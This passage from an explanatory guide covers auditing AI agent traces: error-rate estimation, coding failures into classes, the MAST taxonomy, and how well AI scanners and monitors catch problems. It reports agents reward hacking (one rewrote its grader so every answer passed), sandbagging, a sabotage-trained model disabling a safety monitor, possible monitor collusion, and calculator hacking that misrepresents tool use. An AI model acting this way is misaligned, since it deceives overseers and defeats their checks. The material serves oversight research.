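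False alarms also inflate the estimate. If each reviewer in the first example had also reported six harmless actions as errors, a different six for each reviewer, the estimated total would rise from 40 to 60. Someone should confirm that each reported error is real before counting it.

### When the sampling or the agent changes

All these estimates assume that each new session comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. Fuzzers break this assumption because they learn from earlier inputs, so the chance of discovering a particular error rises during testing. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and introduces new estimators to deal with it.

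One proposed rule is to trust the estimates as soon as the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this rule on programs whose true totals are known. They note that earlier evaluations found that existing estimators tend to underestimate.

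Auditors introduce the same bias when they use early findings to choose later traces. They can still search that way, but should calculate f₁/n only from the part of the sample they drew at random.

The agent can change too. If the company installs a new model on Wednesday, Monday's clean sessions are weak evidence about Thursday's. Kaur shows mathematically that a clean test places no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test situations to those the agent meets in use. New suppliers, tools or instructions could break that link. The auditors should calculate separate estimates for the sessions before and after a major change, even though each estimate will rest on fewer sessions.

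Some errors are so rare that no realistic sample would reveal them. If the invoice agent emptied the company's account once in a million sessions, a 95% chance of seeing a case would take about three million traces, all read perfectly. At 10,000 sessions a week, that is almost six years of traffic. When clean results can't establish safety for a category of harm, Kaur recommends that testers say so openly and rely on other evidence.

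Auditors can sometimes look for a more common event that can lead to the rare one. Suppose the invoice agent repeats a payment without checking whether the first went through in 50 sessions a week, and in 10 of those it had. The unsafe retry occurs in one session in 200, so a perfect reviewer needs to read only 598 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one, compared with 2,995 for a double payment. This works only if the reviewer recognises the retry as a fault even when the company lost no money. It does not help to find disasters that have no such warning signs.

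## How do reviewers turn raw traces into new error classes?

To turn notes on single events into error classes, many researchers who study agents' errors borrow a method from grounded theory, which sociologists developed in the 1960s to build explanations out of interviews and field notes. "Coding" in this method means labelling, not programming. It has three parts:

- In open coding, the reviewer writes a free note on whatever went wrong in a trace and gives the note a short label, or code. There is no list of categories to choose from.
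- In axial coding, the reviewer groups related codes and defines each group.
- The reviewer keeps reading until new traces stop producing new groups or changing old ones, a point called saturation.

### Five notes on the invoice agent

Suppose a reviewer at the invoice company writes these notes on four traces:

| Trace | Note | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank timed out. Agent paid again without checking the account. | Paid again after time-out |
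| 2 | Email server returned an error. Agent resent the payment notice, and the supplier got two. | Resent email after error |
| 3 | Connection dropped while adding a supplier. Agent added it again, so there are two records. | Re-created record after lost connection |
| 4 | Supplier paid twice for one delivery. | Double payment |

The reviewer groups all four under "repeats an action after a failed call, without checking whether it worked". A unique reference for each intended action could cover the whole class.

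The note on a fifth trace reads: "Paid an invoice, then paid the reminder for it. No call failed." The trace doesn't fit the class, and a unique reference wouldn't have prevented the second payment, because the agent meant to make two payments. The reviewer rereads trace 4 and finds that no call failed there either. The supplier had sent the same bill under two invoice numbers.

The reviewer therefore splits the class, keeping traces 1 to 3 in it and moving traces 4 and 5 to a new one, "treats two documents about one debt as two debts". The new class needs a different control, such as comparing each bill with deliveries the company has already paid for.

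### Reading before writing a rubric

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, have turned this method into a routine for software teams. They describe it in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025) and *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026):

1. Collect about 100 varied traces.
2. Have someone who knows the subject read at least 30 of them without AI suggestions and note anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. Beginners should concentrate on the first failure in each trace, because early errors often cause later ones.
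3. Group the notes into classes and count the failures in each.
4. Have an AI agent search the other traces for similar failures, and accept or reject each suggestion.
5. Continue until new traces stop revealing classes or changing them, even if that takes more than 100.

Reviewers save time by noting only the first failure in a trace, but if that failure is a familiar one, they could miss a new kind of error later in the trace. Husain and Shankar also allow reviewers to note every independent failure, which better suits an audit looking for new error classes.

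A person should read the first 30 traces without AI help, because early suggestions from an AI agent can bias their judgment. After 30 to 50 traces, a language model can propose groups of errors, but a person should check them. In an example from *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?*, users keep complaining of "lag" and the model files the complaints under "performance issues", so the team never learns that slow replies are a recurring problem.

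The figure of 100 is a rule of thumb. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that nobody has measured whether it is the right number.

Husain warns against writing a rubric, or list of grading criteria, before looking at any data. A reviewer with a rubric grades against its criteria and has no place to record an error they don't cover. The coffee-ordering agent's basket errors fit none of the criteria, so the scoring model filed them under "brand voice".

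Yanai and Lercher tested a similar idea in *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020). They gave students invented data on the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other produced a picture of a gorilla. All the students had to report their conclusions, and one group also had three hypotheses to test. The students without hypotheses were almost five times as likely to notice the gorilla, according to *The data-hypothesis conversation*.

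*The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that the gorilla was irrelevant, so missing it is not like missing a scientific insight. This is a fair reason not to apply the factor of five to other work. But the students with hypotheses missed something conspicuous in the same data as the other students, and a reviewer busy with a rubric could miss an important error in the same way.

### Criteria that change during reading

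Reviewers also change their idea of what counts as an error as they read. In one user study, nine programmers graded a language model's answers. Five wanted to add criteria as they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass lists that were mostly proper nouns. One admitted to giving bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones.

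This is useful for discovery, but it is another reason to reread the early traces before counting anything. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a study of bugs in software that connects models to tools, labelled 407 bug reports in batches, refined its categories at a meeting after each batch, and finally rechecked every report against the finished list.

One team of reviewers stopped looking for new error classes at the tenth batch, after two batches in a row had produced none. Bai and colleagues, who studied failures hidden by passing tests, also stopped after two batches of 50 traces without a new class. By the rule of three, if 100 traces contain no new class, new classes could still appear in up to about 3% of traces.

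A stopping rule can also depend on the budget. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), AI agents did the coding and stopped when the rate of new codes stayed below 0.2 for two rounds. The researchers chose 0.2 because it was the lowest threshold they could reach at a reasonable computing cost. In each data set, the open coding still found a kind of failure that the existing human-made list could not express.

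### Grouping by mechanism or by place

Reviewers have to decide whether to group errors by where they appeared or by what caused them. If the invoice company grouped its five traces by place, the payment group would contain traces 1, 4 and 5, which need two different controls. The unsafe retries would be spread across payments, emails and supplier records, and three teams might each fix their own part.

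Wu first sorted the personal assistant's failures by the job or file that had failed, but discarded that draft because the same mechanisms kept turning up in unrelated jobs. For example, developers had copied error-suppressing code from one script to another. Repairing one job would have left the other copies in place, but a single scanner could search every script for them.

The same symptom can also have several causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have supplied a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have returned a malformed reply that the agent didn't check. A class called "tool failure" would combine three problems that need different repairs.

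The main argument for grouping errors by where they happen is that people can see where an error happened but have to infer why. Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) reports a test in which experts annotated about 50 failed traces. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, their agreement was 0.865 on the location of errors but only 0.094 on the type, which they chose from a fixed list.

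However, the experts often described an error in similar words even when they assigned it different types. When Atla grouped these descriptions afterwards, agreement rose to 0.759, so the fixed list seems to have caused much of the disagreement. The test was small, though, and Atla sells software that groups errors in this way.

Training can help too. *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, trained annotators to distinguish the final symptom from the earliest mistake that caused it. They agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases and on the broad category in 94.6%, although these percentages include agreement by chance.

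Reviewers can define error classes by mechanism and record where each error occurred in a separate field, which keeps the advantages of classifying by both. If a trace doesn't show the mechanism, they should record the mechanism as unknown instead of guessing.

### How MAST was built

The best-known list of agent failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It covers systems that divide a task among several agents, such as one that writes code and another that tests it. To build it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, open-coded more than 150 traces from five systems until they reached saturation. The full study covered seven systems and involved six expert annotators. The list has 14 failure modes in three groups:

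| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeys the task specification; disobeys its role; repeats steps; loses conversation history; doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation; doesn't ask for clarification; drifts from the task; withholds information; ignores another agent's input; acts against its own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stops too early; verifies incompletely or not at all; verifies incorrectly |

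Three annotators checked whether they could apply the list consistently. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 traces and each marks 10 as containing an unsafe retry, but only five of their choices match. They agree on 90 traces, the five that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Two people who each marked 10 traces at random would agree on about 82. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

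In the first round, the MAST annotators reached a kappa, a measure of agreement, of only 0.24. They discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and labeled new sets of five traces, reaching 0.92 and 0.84. On systems they had not used to build the list of error classes, kappa was 0.79.

The improvement shows how much clear definitions matter, but five traces is a very small test. The published data set, *MAD*, has 1,642 traces with MAST labels, while its file for the human agreement study has 19.

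### How later researchers revised MAST

Some later researchers adapted MAST to other kinds of systems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts it to single agents by dropping failures that require a second agent, treating communication breakdowns as information lost between steps, and adding errors in identifying what is on the screen.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studies agents that work for different people or companies and can't see each other's files. It derives 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs. In one of these modes, an agent reports that a document was "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that has it.

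Li, Bahsoon and Chen built a broader list of 65 failure types and found that 63% of the 1,196 failures they collected from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. That percentage depends on how they matched the two lists. When they examined 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 based on the matching. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. Part of the gap also comes from a difference in scope, since the most common type on GitHub was the failure of an outside service or tool.

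MAST can also be criticised for describing what a reader sees without explaining it. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative analysis with language models, says MAST describes patterns but offers no interpretive explanation. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) merges MAST modes into four broader categories and treats these as symptoms, not causes. For example, an agent might repeat a step because it lost the conversation history or because a tool returned an unclear error, and each cause needs a different control. MAST's modes are therefore more useful as a reminder of what to look for than as finished error classes.

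Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped create MAST, now argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that no fixed list of error codes can be complete. They present AdaMAST, software that builds a separate list from each system's traces. Among lists for six subject areas, two lists shared on average only 14% of their combined codes. The overlap rose to 50% when the researchers mapped the codes to broad families.

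A fixed list can still work well. A coding agent that used a list to check its own work solved 34 of 50 tasks with the fixed MAST list and 35 with an AdaMAST list. A public list can also expose gaps in a local one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an early list that left out the most common failures in the project's own traces, even though public lists covered related ones. Auditors can avoid such gaps by reading their own traces first and then comparing their classes with a public list.

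### Expectation, hindsight and too many classes

Reviewers who write free notes can still see what they expect. In the invoice example, the reviewer had just read three failed calls and assumed that trace 4 contained another. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* argues that any scene contains a vast number of things to notice, and that each is obvious only to someone looking for it. An accountant and an engineer would probably notice different errors in the same trace.

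Organisations should have at least two people label part of the sample independently. Husain and Shankar prefer a single expert with the final say, which makes the labels consistent but leaves nobody to notice what the expert overlooks.

Disagreements between raters show where a definition is unclear. When two raters sorted 29 of Bai and colleagues' cases, they chose the same category for 22. In five of the other seven, one rater thought there was no real failure, so the raters needed a clearer definition of failure more than better categories. Experts can disagree even more. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators judged whether agents had properly established the facts they shared, and their Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement that allows more than two raters) was only 0.398.

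Coders can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that the classes are right. AdaMAST accepts a list only when four AI annotators reach a kappa of at least 0.75, and the paper acknowledges that this shows consistency, not correctness. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

Hindsight is harder to avoid, because reviewers often need to know how a session ended to find the cause. The CUADebug annotators confirmed the failure, then worked backwards to the earliest mistake. A reviewer who knows that an invoice was paid twice may call the second payment careless even if the agent had checked the account and found no sign of the first. One remedy is to show another reviewer the trace only up to the suspect step and ask what the agent should do next. If that reviewer would also have paid,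 the company should improve the information the agent receives.

Blind re-coding tests whether the labels depend on the original coder. Li, Bahsoon and Chen had a second person label 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 from published research without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.79, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot before they clarified the rules. The second person also reviewed 50 steps that contained no failure, but the paper doesn't report those results separately, which would have shown how often a coder sees an error where there is none.

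Classes also tend to multiply and overlap. TRAIL, another set of annotated agent traces, has separate categories for "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance". According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), annotators gave both labels to one model response that skipped a planned search, so a single failure counted twice. Several labels are reasonable when an incident has several faults. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which began with open coding of 200 random incidents, allows an incident to have more than one of its 12 failure modes if the reports support each one.

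Li, Bahsoon and Chen used rules to limit the number of classes. They merged labels for the same mechanism, split similar-looking failures when the cause, warning signs or repair differed, and kept a class only if it helped with diagnosis or engineering. Wu split an existing class or added a new one only after two failures in a row fitted no existing class. This keeps auditors from creating a class for a single odd case, but they shouldn't wait for a second case if the first did serious harm.

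The "other" category that Dubois and colleagues suggest for scanners works equally well for human reviewers, as long as they explain why an error doesn't fit the existing classes. Someone has to reread the category regularly, because it can grow large. Li, Bahsoon and Chen used a general label for failures outside the agent's control when the evidence didn't support anything more specific. It was the third most common type in their GitHub data, with 6.4% of the failures. Under their rules, coders return to such cases when a log, comment or repair reveals the mechanism.

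## How well do AI reviewers find errors in traces?

AI reviewers are good at recognising errors that someone has described to them. There is much less evidence that they notice errors nobody has described, which is what a discovery audit needs. For example, a scanner told to "flag any session that pays one invoice twice" has a description to match, while one told to "report anything that seems wrong" has to work out that the second payment is a mistake. Most published scores measure recognition, so they mainly show how well a scanner can search for an error class once people have found it.

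### Scanners with instructions

An instructed scanner is a language model that receives a trace, a definition of an error and a set of possible answers. Dubois and colleagues built one after agents did unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity challenges, and some of the traces showed agents refusing to take key steps:

1. They searched the traces for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed those with other wording.
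2. They wrote definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal.
3. They ran the scanner on ten traces, then on 20, and corrected its instructions. At first it sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity challenge instead of grading the trace.
4. They compared its answers with human labels on 400 samples.

The scanner scored an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether a refusal had occurred, and chose the right category 99% of the time. While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had given up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. The F1 score had measured agreement with the earlier definition, which left out this way of refusing.

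Harder tests use misbehaviour that agents may try to hide. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them. Some runs contain reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by breaking the task's rules, and others contain sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. When METR set AI reviewers to wrongly flag 5% of harmless runs, the best caught 80–90% of the misbehaviour. Access to the agent's written reasoning helped greatly with sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which is usually visible in the code.

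*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran these tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% false positive rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, an agent changed the function that graded its work so that every answer passed, and every model recognised this as reward hacking. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, with three false alarms for every two real catches.

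These catch rates may overstate how much reviewers would catch in everyday use. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking through unusual scores, automatic classification and searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so the test leaves out any hacking that all these methods missed. Most of the sandbagging examples came from models that METR had told to sandbag, and METR warns that these examples are often obvious.

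### Why most flags can be false

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how rare the error is. If p is the prevalence, s the scanner's sensitivity and f its false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are real = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the invoice company's scanner catches 98% of double payments and wrongly flags 2% of other sessions. On average, it flags 9.8 of the week's 10 double payments and about 200 harmless sessions, so fewer than 5 in 100 flags point to a double payment.

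| False positive rate | False alarms a week | Double payments flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9.8 | 2% |
| 2% | 200 | 9.8 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.8 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9.8 | 91% |

If 5% of sessions contained the error, about 72% of the sessions flagged by the scanner with the 2% false positive rate would actually contain it. The ratio in the news summary also depends on how common the error is, so it can't be carried over to another system. With a 98% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate, three false alarms for every two catches would mean that about 3% of the traces contained reward hacking. If only 0.1% did, there would be about 51 false alarms for each catch.

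People have to read these flags. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI companies usually have monitors flag suspicious activity and human reviewers judge it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week. At that pace, reviewing one week's 210 flags from the invoice agent would take seven weeks.

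Such a scanner is still useful if the company only needs to see a few examples. To have a 95% chance of finding a double payment, a reviewer needs to read about 55 flagged sessions, compared with about 2,590 sessions drawn at random. But this works only if someone has already described double payments to the scanner.

The company could also require two scanners to agree. If their mistakes were independent, they would both flag about 9.6 double payments and four harmless sessions, so 70% of the joint flags would be real. In practice, both scanners tend to flag the same unusual but harmless sessions. If the second scanner repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 100 would remain, and fewer than one joint flag in ten would be real.

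Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet feasible where an organisation must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This is true of common errors. To estimate prevalence from a scanner's results, auditors subtract the expected false alarms:

estimated prevalence = (share of sessions flagged − f) / (s − f)

For the invoice agent, the scanner flags 2.096% of sessions, and the formula gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. If the company thought the false positive rate was 1.9% instead of 2%, the estimate would double to 0.2%. For an error in 10% of sessions, the same mistake would raise the estimate only to 10.1%. To estimate how common a rare error is, a company should have people check the flagged sessions and a random sample of unflagged ones.

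### Finding the step that went wrong

Other tools start with a run that is known to have failed and look for the step that caused the failure. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces one called AgentRx, which works in four stages:

1. It converts traces from different systems into a common format.
2. It writes checks based on the descriptions of the agent's tools and the organisation's policies, such as "do not delete data without user confirmation".
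3. It goes through the trace step by step, applies each check where it is relevant, and records every violation with the evidence.
4. A language model uses this record and a list of nine failure categories to choose the first step from which the run could not recover.

Microsoft tested AgentRx on 115 failed runs from customer service, computer troubleshooting, and web and file tasks. People had marked the decisive step in each run. AgentRx was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at finding that step than simply prompting a language model, and 22.9 points more accurate at naming the cause. The announcement gives only these gains, not how often the tool is right.

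AgentRx would help the invoice company investigate a double payment it already knew about. In a discovery audit, nobody has marked the sessions containing the two payments as failures, and neither payment breaks a rule about the payment tool or new suppliers. If the company wrote a policy that the agent must pay each invoice only once, AgentRx could turn it into a check, but by then the company would have discovered the error.

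Atla used step-by-step reading to detect failed runs as well as to locate errors. It gave a language model traces from a customer-service test and asked whether each run had failed. The model caught 55% of the failures when it was given the whole trace in one prompt, and 72% when another model had first commented on each step. Atla sells this method and ran the test itself, and it doesn't report how many successful runs the model wrongly called failures. That matters because Atla tuned the commenting model to flag too much rather than too little.

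Human experts agreed with 88.5% of the places that Atla's model flagged but with only 64.3% of its explanations. An auditor could therefore use such flags to decide where to read, then work out independently what went wrong. Locating and classifying errors together is harder still. The *Insights Generator* paper reports that the best models scored only 11% on TRAIL, the set of annotated traces with overlapping categories. Newer models would probably do better.

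### Grouping summaries

Clustering tools don't need a definition of the error. An early example is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations:

1. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
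3. A clustering program groups the summaries that are close together.
4. A language model names and describes each group, then arranges the groups into broader ones.
5. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few users or conversations.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that was producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the group stood out because the accounts used similar prompts.

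Later tools apply the same idea to agents. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, summarises, clusters and searches agent transcripts for people to review. Atla clusters comments on errors instead of summaries of whole sessions. An AI judge rated 87.5% of the patterns from clustering as specific, compared with 54.7% of those a language model found when given all the comments at once. For example, one vague pattern found without clustering was "inappropriate handoffs", while clustering separated handoffs to a nonexistent agent from failures to hand over to a support agent. The judge was imperfect, with a recall of 0.714 when Atla compared it with people.

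Atla also matches each new set of clusters to the previous set by how many traces they share, so a company can follow a known error from week to week while new clusters appear.

Clustering would group a double payment summarised as "agent paid a supplier invoice after a connection problem" with hundreds of harmless sessions. Even if the 10 double payments formed their own group, a minimum group size could remove them. Clustering is more useful for organising errors that reviewers have already noted than for finding them.

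### Questions about a whole collection

Judges who read traces one at a time miss errors that are spread over several, as Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point out. *Insights Generator*, from the data company Scale AI, lets a user ask an open question about a whole collection, such as why an agent fails. It divides the work between three kinds of AI agent:

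1. An orchestrator breaks the question into parts and assigns them.
2. Scouts read small samples of traces and suggest possible patterns.
3. Investigators each test one suggestion against every trace and mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
4. The orchestrator sends out more scouts or investigators if needed, then writes a report giving each confirmed pattern's prevalence and the traces that support it.

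In one collection, agents in 17 traces changed the same Excel setting to fix a problem, and all 17 failed. *Insights Generator* notes that the change looks reasonable in any single trace. Only comparing the traces showed that agents kept trying a repair that had no effect.

Scale AI tested whether the reports helped people improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent originally completed 27% of its tasks. Experts who used reports from *Insights Generator* raised this by 30.4 percentage points, while experts who used reports from the strongest alternative raised it by 16.2. When an AI judge compared reports on two sets of tasks, those from *Insights Generator* had a win rate of 76% against other systems, and the next best had 60.7%. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had also written the reports, but GPT-5.4 ranked the systems in nearly the same order on those tasks.

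These results are good evidence that the reports are useful, but they don't measure how many errors the tool misses. *Insights Generator* covered about as many known patterns as its competitors. The list of known patterns came from the systems' own reports, so an error that every system missed could not lower any system's score.

The scouts' samples also limit what the tool can discover. If scouts read 200 of the 10,000 invoice sessions, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing a double payment. The investigators read every trace, but only to test patterns that a scout has suggested. More rounds of scouting would raise the chance, and so would assigning some scouts to sessions with time-outs.

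### Noticing what nobody described

To measure how well an AI reviewer notices errors that nobody has described to it, researchers can hide a problem and not tell the reviewer what it is. Anthropic did this with three models that it had trained to sabotage the company's work. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, instead disabled the monitor's detection of misbehaviour. Anthropic's AI auditor, working alone, identified one of the three models. A person identified the other two by reading the transcripts with the highest suspicion scores.

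The auditor's scores were useful even where its conclusions were wrong, because a person used them to find the right transcripts. Three models are too few to give a reliable rate. The sabotage was also overt, and subtler sabotage would probably be harder to find.

*AuditBench*, a larger test from Anthropic, found a similar weakness. An AI agent used various tools to investigate 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to improve the agent's results, because the agent didn't use them enough, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. The agent could question the models, whereas a reviewer of traces has only the record. But the reviewer also has to work out an explanation from the evidence, and may fail in the same way.

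Auditors should therefore read a sample of an AI reviewer's notes as well as its verdicts, because the notes may describe an error that the verdict does not reflect, as with the coffee orders.

### Validating a scanner

Before relying on a scanner, an organisation needs to measure both what it misses and what it wrongly flags. Dubois and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Run the scanner on a collection of traces.
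2. Choose traces to check from each category of its answers, including uncertain cases and traces it didn't flag.
3. Have people label these traces without seeing the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for an objective fact, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but subjective judgments need several.
4. Compare the labels with the scanner's answers, and calculate its error rates.

Traces chosen from each category don't represent the whole collection, so the auditors have to weight the results. Suppose the invoice scanner flags 210 sessions, of which 10 contain double payments. Reviewers also read 400 of the 9,790 unflagged sessions and find one more session with a double payment. That session represents about 24 like it in the whole collection, so the scanner's estimated sensitivity falls from 100% to about 29%. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single trace,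 but if reviewers had read only the flagged sessions, the auditors wouldn't have known that the scanner missed any double payments.

Most random traces contain no error, so they are good for measuring a scanner's false alarms but poor for measuring its sensitivity to a rare error. If a scanner catches about 80% of faults, auditors need about 60 faulty traces to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points. They would have to read about 60,000 random invoice sessions to collect 60 double payments.

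Auditors can plant errors instead, for example by adding a second payment to copies of 60 ordinary traces. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so auditors should also keep every real error they find for later tests. They need to report false alarms as well as the share of errors caught. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), training a small model on planted faults raised the share of faults it located from 48.2% to 83.4%, but its false positive rate reached 81.2%, so a flag from that model is weak evidence of an error.

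The harmless traces in a test matter as much as the faulty ones, because if they were all successes, a scanner could score well just by flagging failed runs. An agent that honestly fails may try several odd approaches, which can look like cheating, so *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes.

Human labels can also be wrong or follow a different definition. For *hacktrace* (2026), an outside annotator labelled 305 coding runs without seeing the AI judge's answers, and disagreed with the judge on nine. In five of these, the agent had altered a test file, which the annotator didn't count as a shortcut. Only two were clear false alarms. The annotator used a language model to help read the code, so the check was not completely independent.

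Auditors should test the scanner with the same evidence it will have in use. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task, the agent's trace and the result, but no records from the surrounding system. The model missed 65% of reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of clean runs. *BenchShield* concludes that the trace alone doesn't contain enough evidence. Lack of evidence may be part of the reason, but it doesn't fully explain why the model flagged clean runs more often than hacked ones, since a model only guessing would flag both about equally often. The sample was small, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but the model may also have relied on misleading signs.

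A rule for combining suspicious actions may also fail on different tasks. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) flagged a trace if one action seemed malicious or three seemed suspicious. The second condition added eight correct detections and one false alarm on one set of traces, but two correct detections and five false alarms on another.

Some models refuse to review traces, and safety filters block some requests. In the same study, the model provider's safety filter rejected 15 of 347 requests in one version of the audit. Neutral instructions didn't stop the rejections, but removing the word "silently" did. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both refused to label the logs in Hall and Thompson's study. An organisation should record each refusal as an unread trace and send it to another reviewer, because refusals may be most common for traces that show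 the worst behaviour.

A second model can argue against each of the scanner's flags. For a suspected double payment, it would look for evidence that both payments were correct, such as a second delivery, and cite the relevant lines. A person would then check both models' arguments against the trace. This could reduce false alarms, but it can't find errors that the scanner missed. To look for those, the second model could take a sample of unflagged traces and argue that each one contains an error. It would probably object to something even in a clean trace, so a person would have to check each claim. Auditors can test whether the second model helps by running it on the planted errors and on known clean traces.

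The organisation should repeat the validation whenever it changes the scanner's model or instructions, and whenever the agent changes. A monitor may keep applying rules written for the old model to a new one, according to an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, reported by Help Net Security.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer built on the same model as the agent, or on a similar one, may make the same mistakes. If the invoice agent treats a timed-out payment as failed, the reviewer may do the same and fail to flag the second payment. Dubois and colleagues also warn that language models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. A model might also deliberately conceal misconduct by another copy of itself.

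People raised this objection when OpenAI described its use of GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents. A member of the monitoring team replied that OpenAI relies mainly on its most powerful models but also checks every session several times with different monitors, including older models. The team member acknowledged that OpenAI needs to watch for collusion and measure it, and added that the main misbehaviour seen so far was an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it.

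Using several monitors is a sensible precaution against one model covering up its own misconduct. It gives less protection against unintentional mistakes that the monitors share, and older models may have learned from much of the same material. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs when judging whether agents had cheated. People also labelled a few runs, mostly difficult ones. The two models agreed with each other on 23 of these, but the human label differed from theirs on five of the 23. Similarly, Dong's AI reviewers came from three families of models, which all missed about half of the faulty programs.

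More monitors can also mean more false alarms. If three monitors each wrongly flag 2% of sessions, independently, and a flag from any one is enough, together they will wrongly flag about 6%. Requiring them to agree would reduce false alarms but miss an error that only one of them detected. For a discovery audit, it makes more sense to have people read some of the sessions on which the monitors disagree.

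The agent's own account of its work can mislead any reviewer. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, people who review code tend to accept the agent's explanation of it, and the tests meant to catch errors can share the agent's consistent blind spots. METR noticed that an AI reviewer often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An organisation can reduce this influence by having reviewers examine the actions and tool outputs before the agent's final report.

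## What have audits of real agent traces found?

Most published audits of real traces have measured kinds of error that were already known. OpenAI's researchers identified one new class, called calculator hacking, but most of the traffic they examined was chat in which the model had access to tools such as a browser, rather than long agent sessions.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user could believe an answer came from a source when the model had only calculated it. A check for browser use would not catch this, because the model did use the browser.

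The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's list of known misbehaviours had no category for it at the time, so no existing measurement covered it. Williams and colleagues later tested whether an audit could have found it before the release. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
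2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit over the responses to look for misbehaviour that isn't on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, and have a language model with fixed instructions measure how common each kind is.
5. After the release, repeat the measurement on real conversations with the new model.

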